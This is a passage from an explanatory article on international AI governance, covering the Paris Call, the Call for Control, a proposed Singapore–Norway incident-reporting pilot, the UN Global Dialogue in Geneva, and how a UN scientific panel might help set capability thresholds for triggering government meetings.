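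In early December, less than a month after the Paris meeting, there is no sign of the Paris repository or of a start date for Singapore's pilot. It would be unfair to call either a failure yet. The pilot should be easier to judge, because Singapore and Norway could begin with a short form and a few willing companies. Cost would be a poor excuse if they had not exchanged a report by late 2027.

### The calls and the UN dialogue in Geneva

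The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July, before the leaders issued any of these calls. It drew people from more than 170 countries, many more than the autumn coalitions included, but the coalitions could agree on detailed wording without consulting almost every government.

Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call names the Dialogue. The Paris Call mentions the UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and Evian. But the Call for Control addresses its third demand to all UN members and asks them to build on existing international mechanisms. The Dialogue could be one of these, since any new UN institution or framework convention would need support far beyond the original 20 countries.

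The smaller groups could contribute something more useful than another declaration. Singapore, for example, could present the results of its pilot, including which reports companies refused to share, and ask other countries to join a scheme that already had forms and staff. That would follow Wong's suggestion to start with practical work and build a wider framework later. Governments outside the original group would still want to be able to change the forms, especially if most of the incidents in the pilot came from rich countries.

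The UN's scientific panel could help set capability thresholds. Bengio co-chairs it, and his nonprofit LawZero supported the Paris Call. The panel can advise on whether a test reliably detects that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. UN members would then have to decide which test result should trigger a meeting, how soon they must meet, and whether the developer has to stop while they talk.
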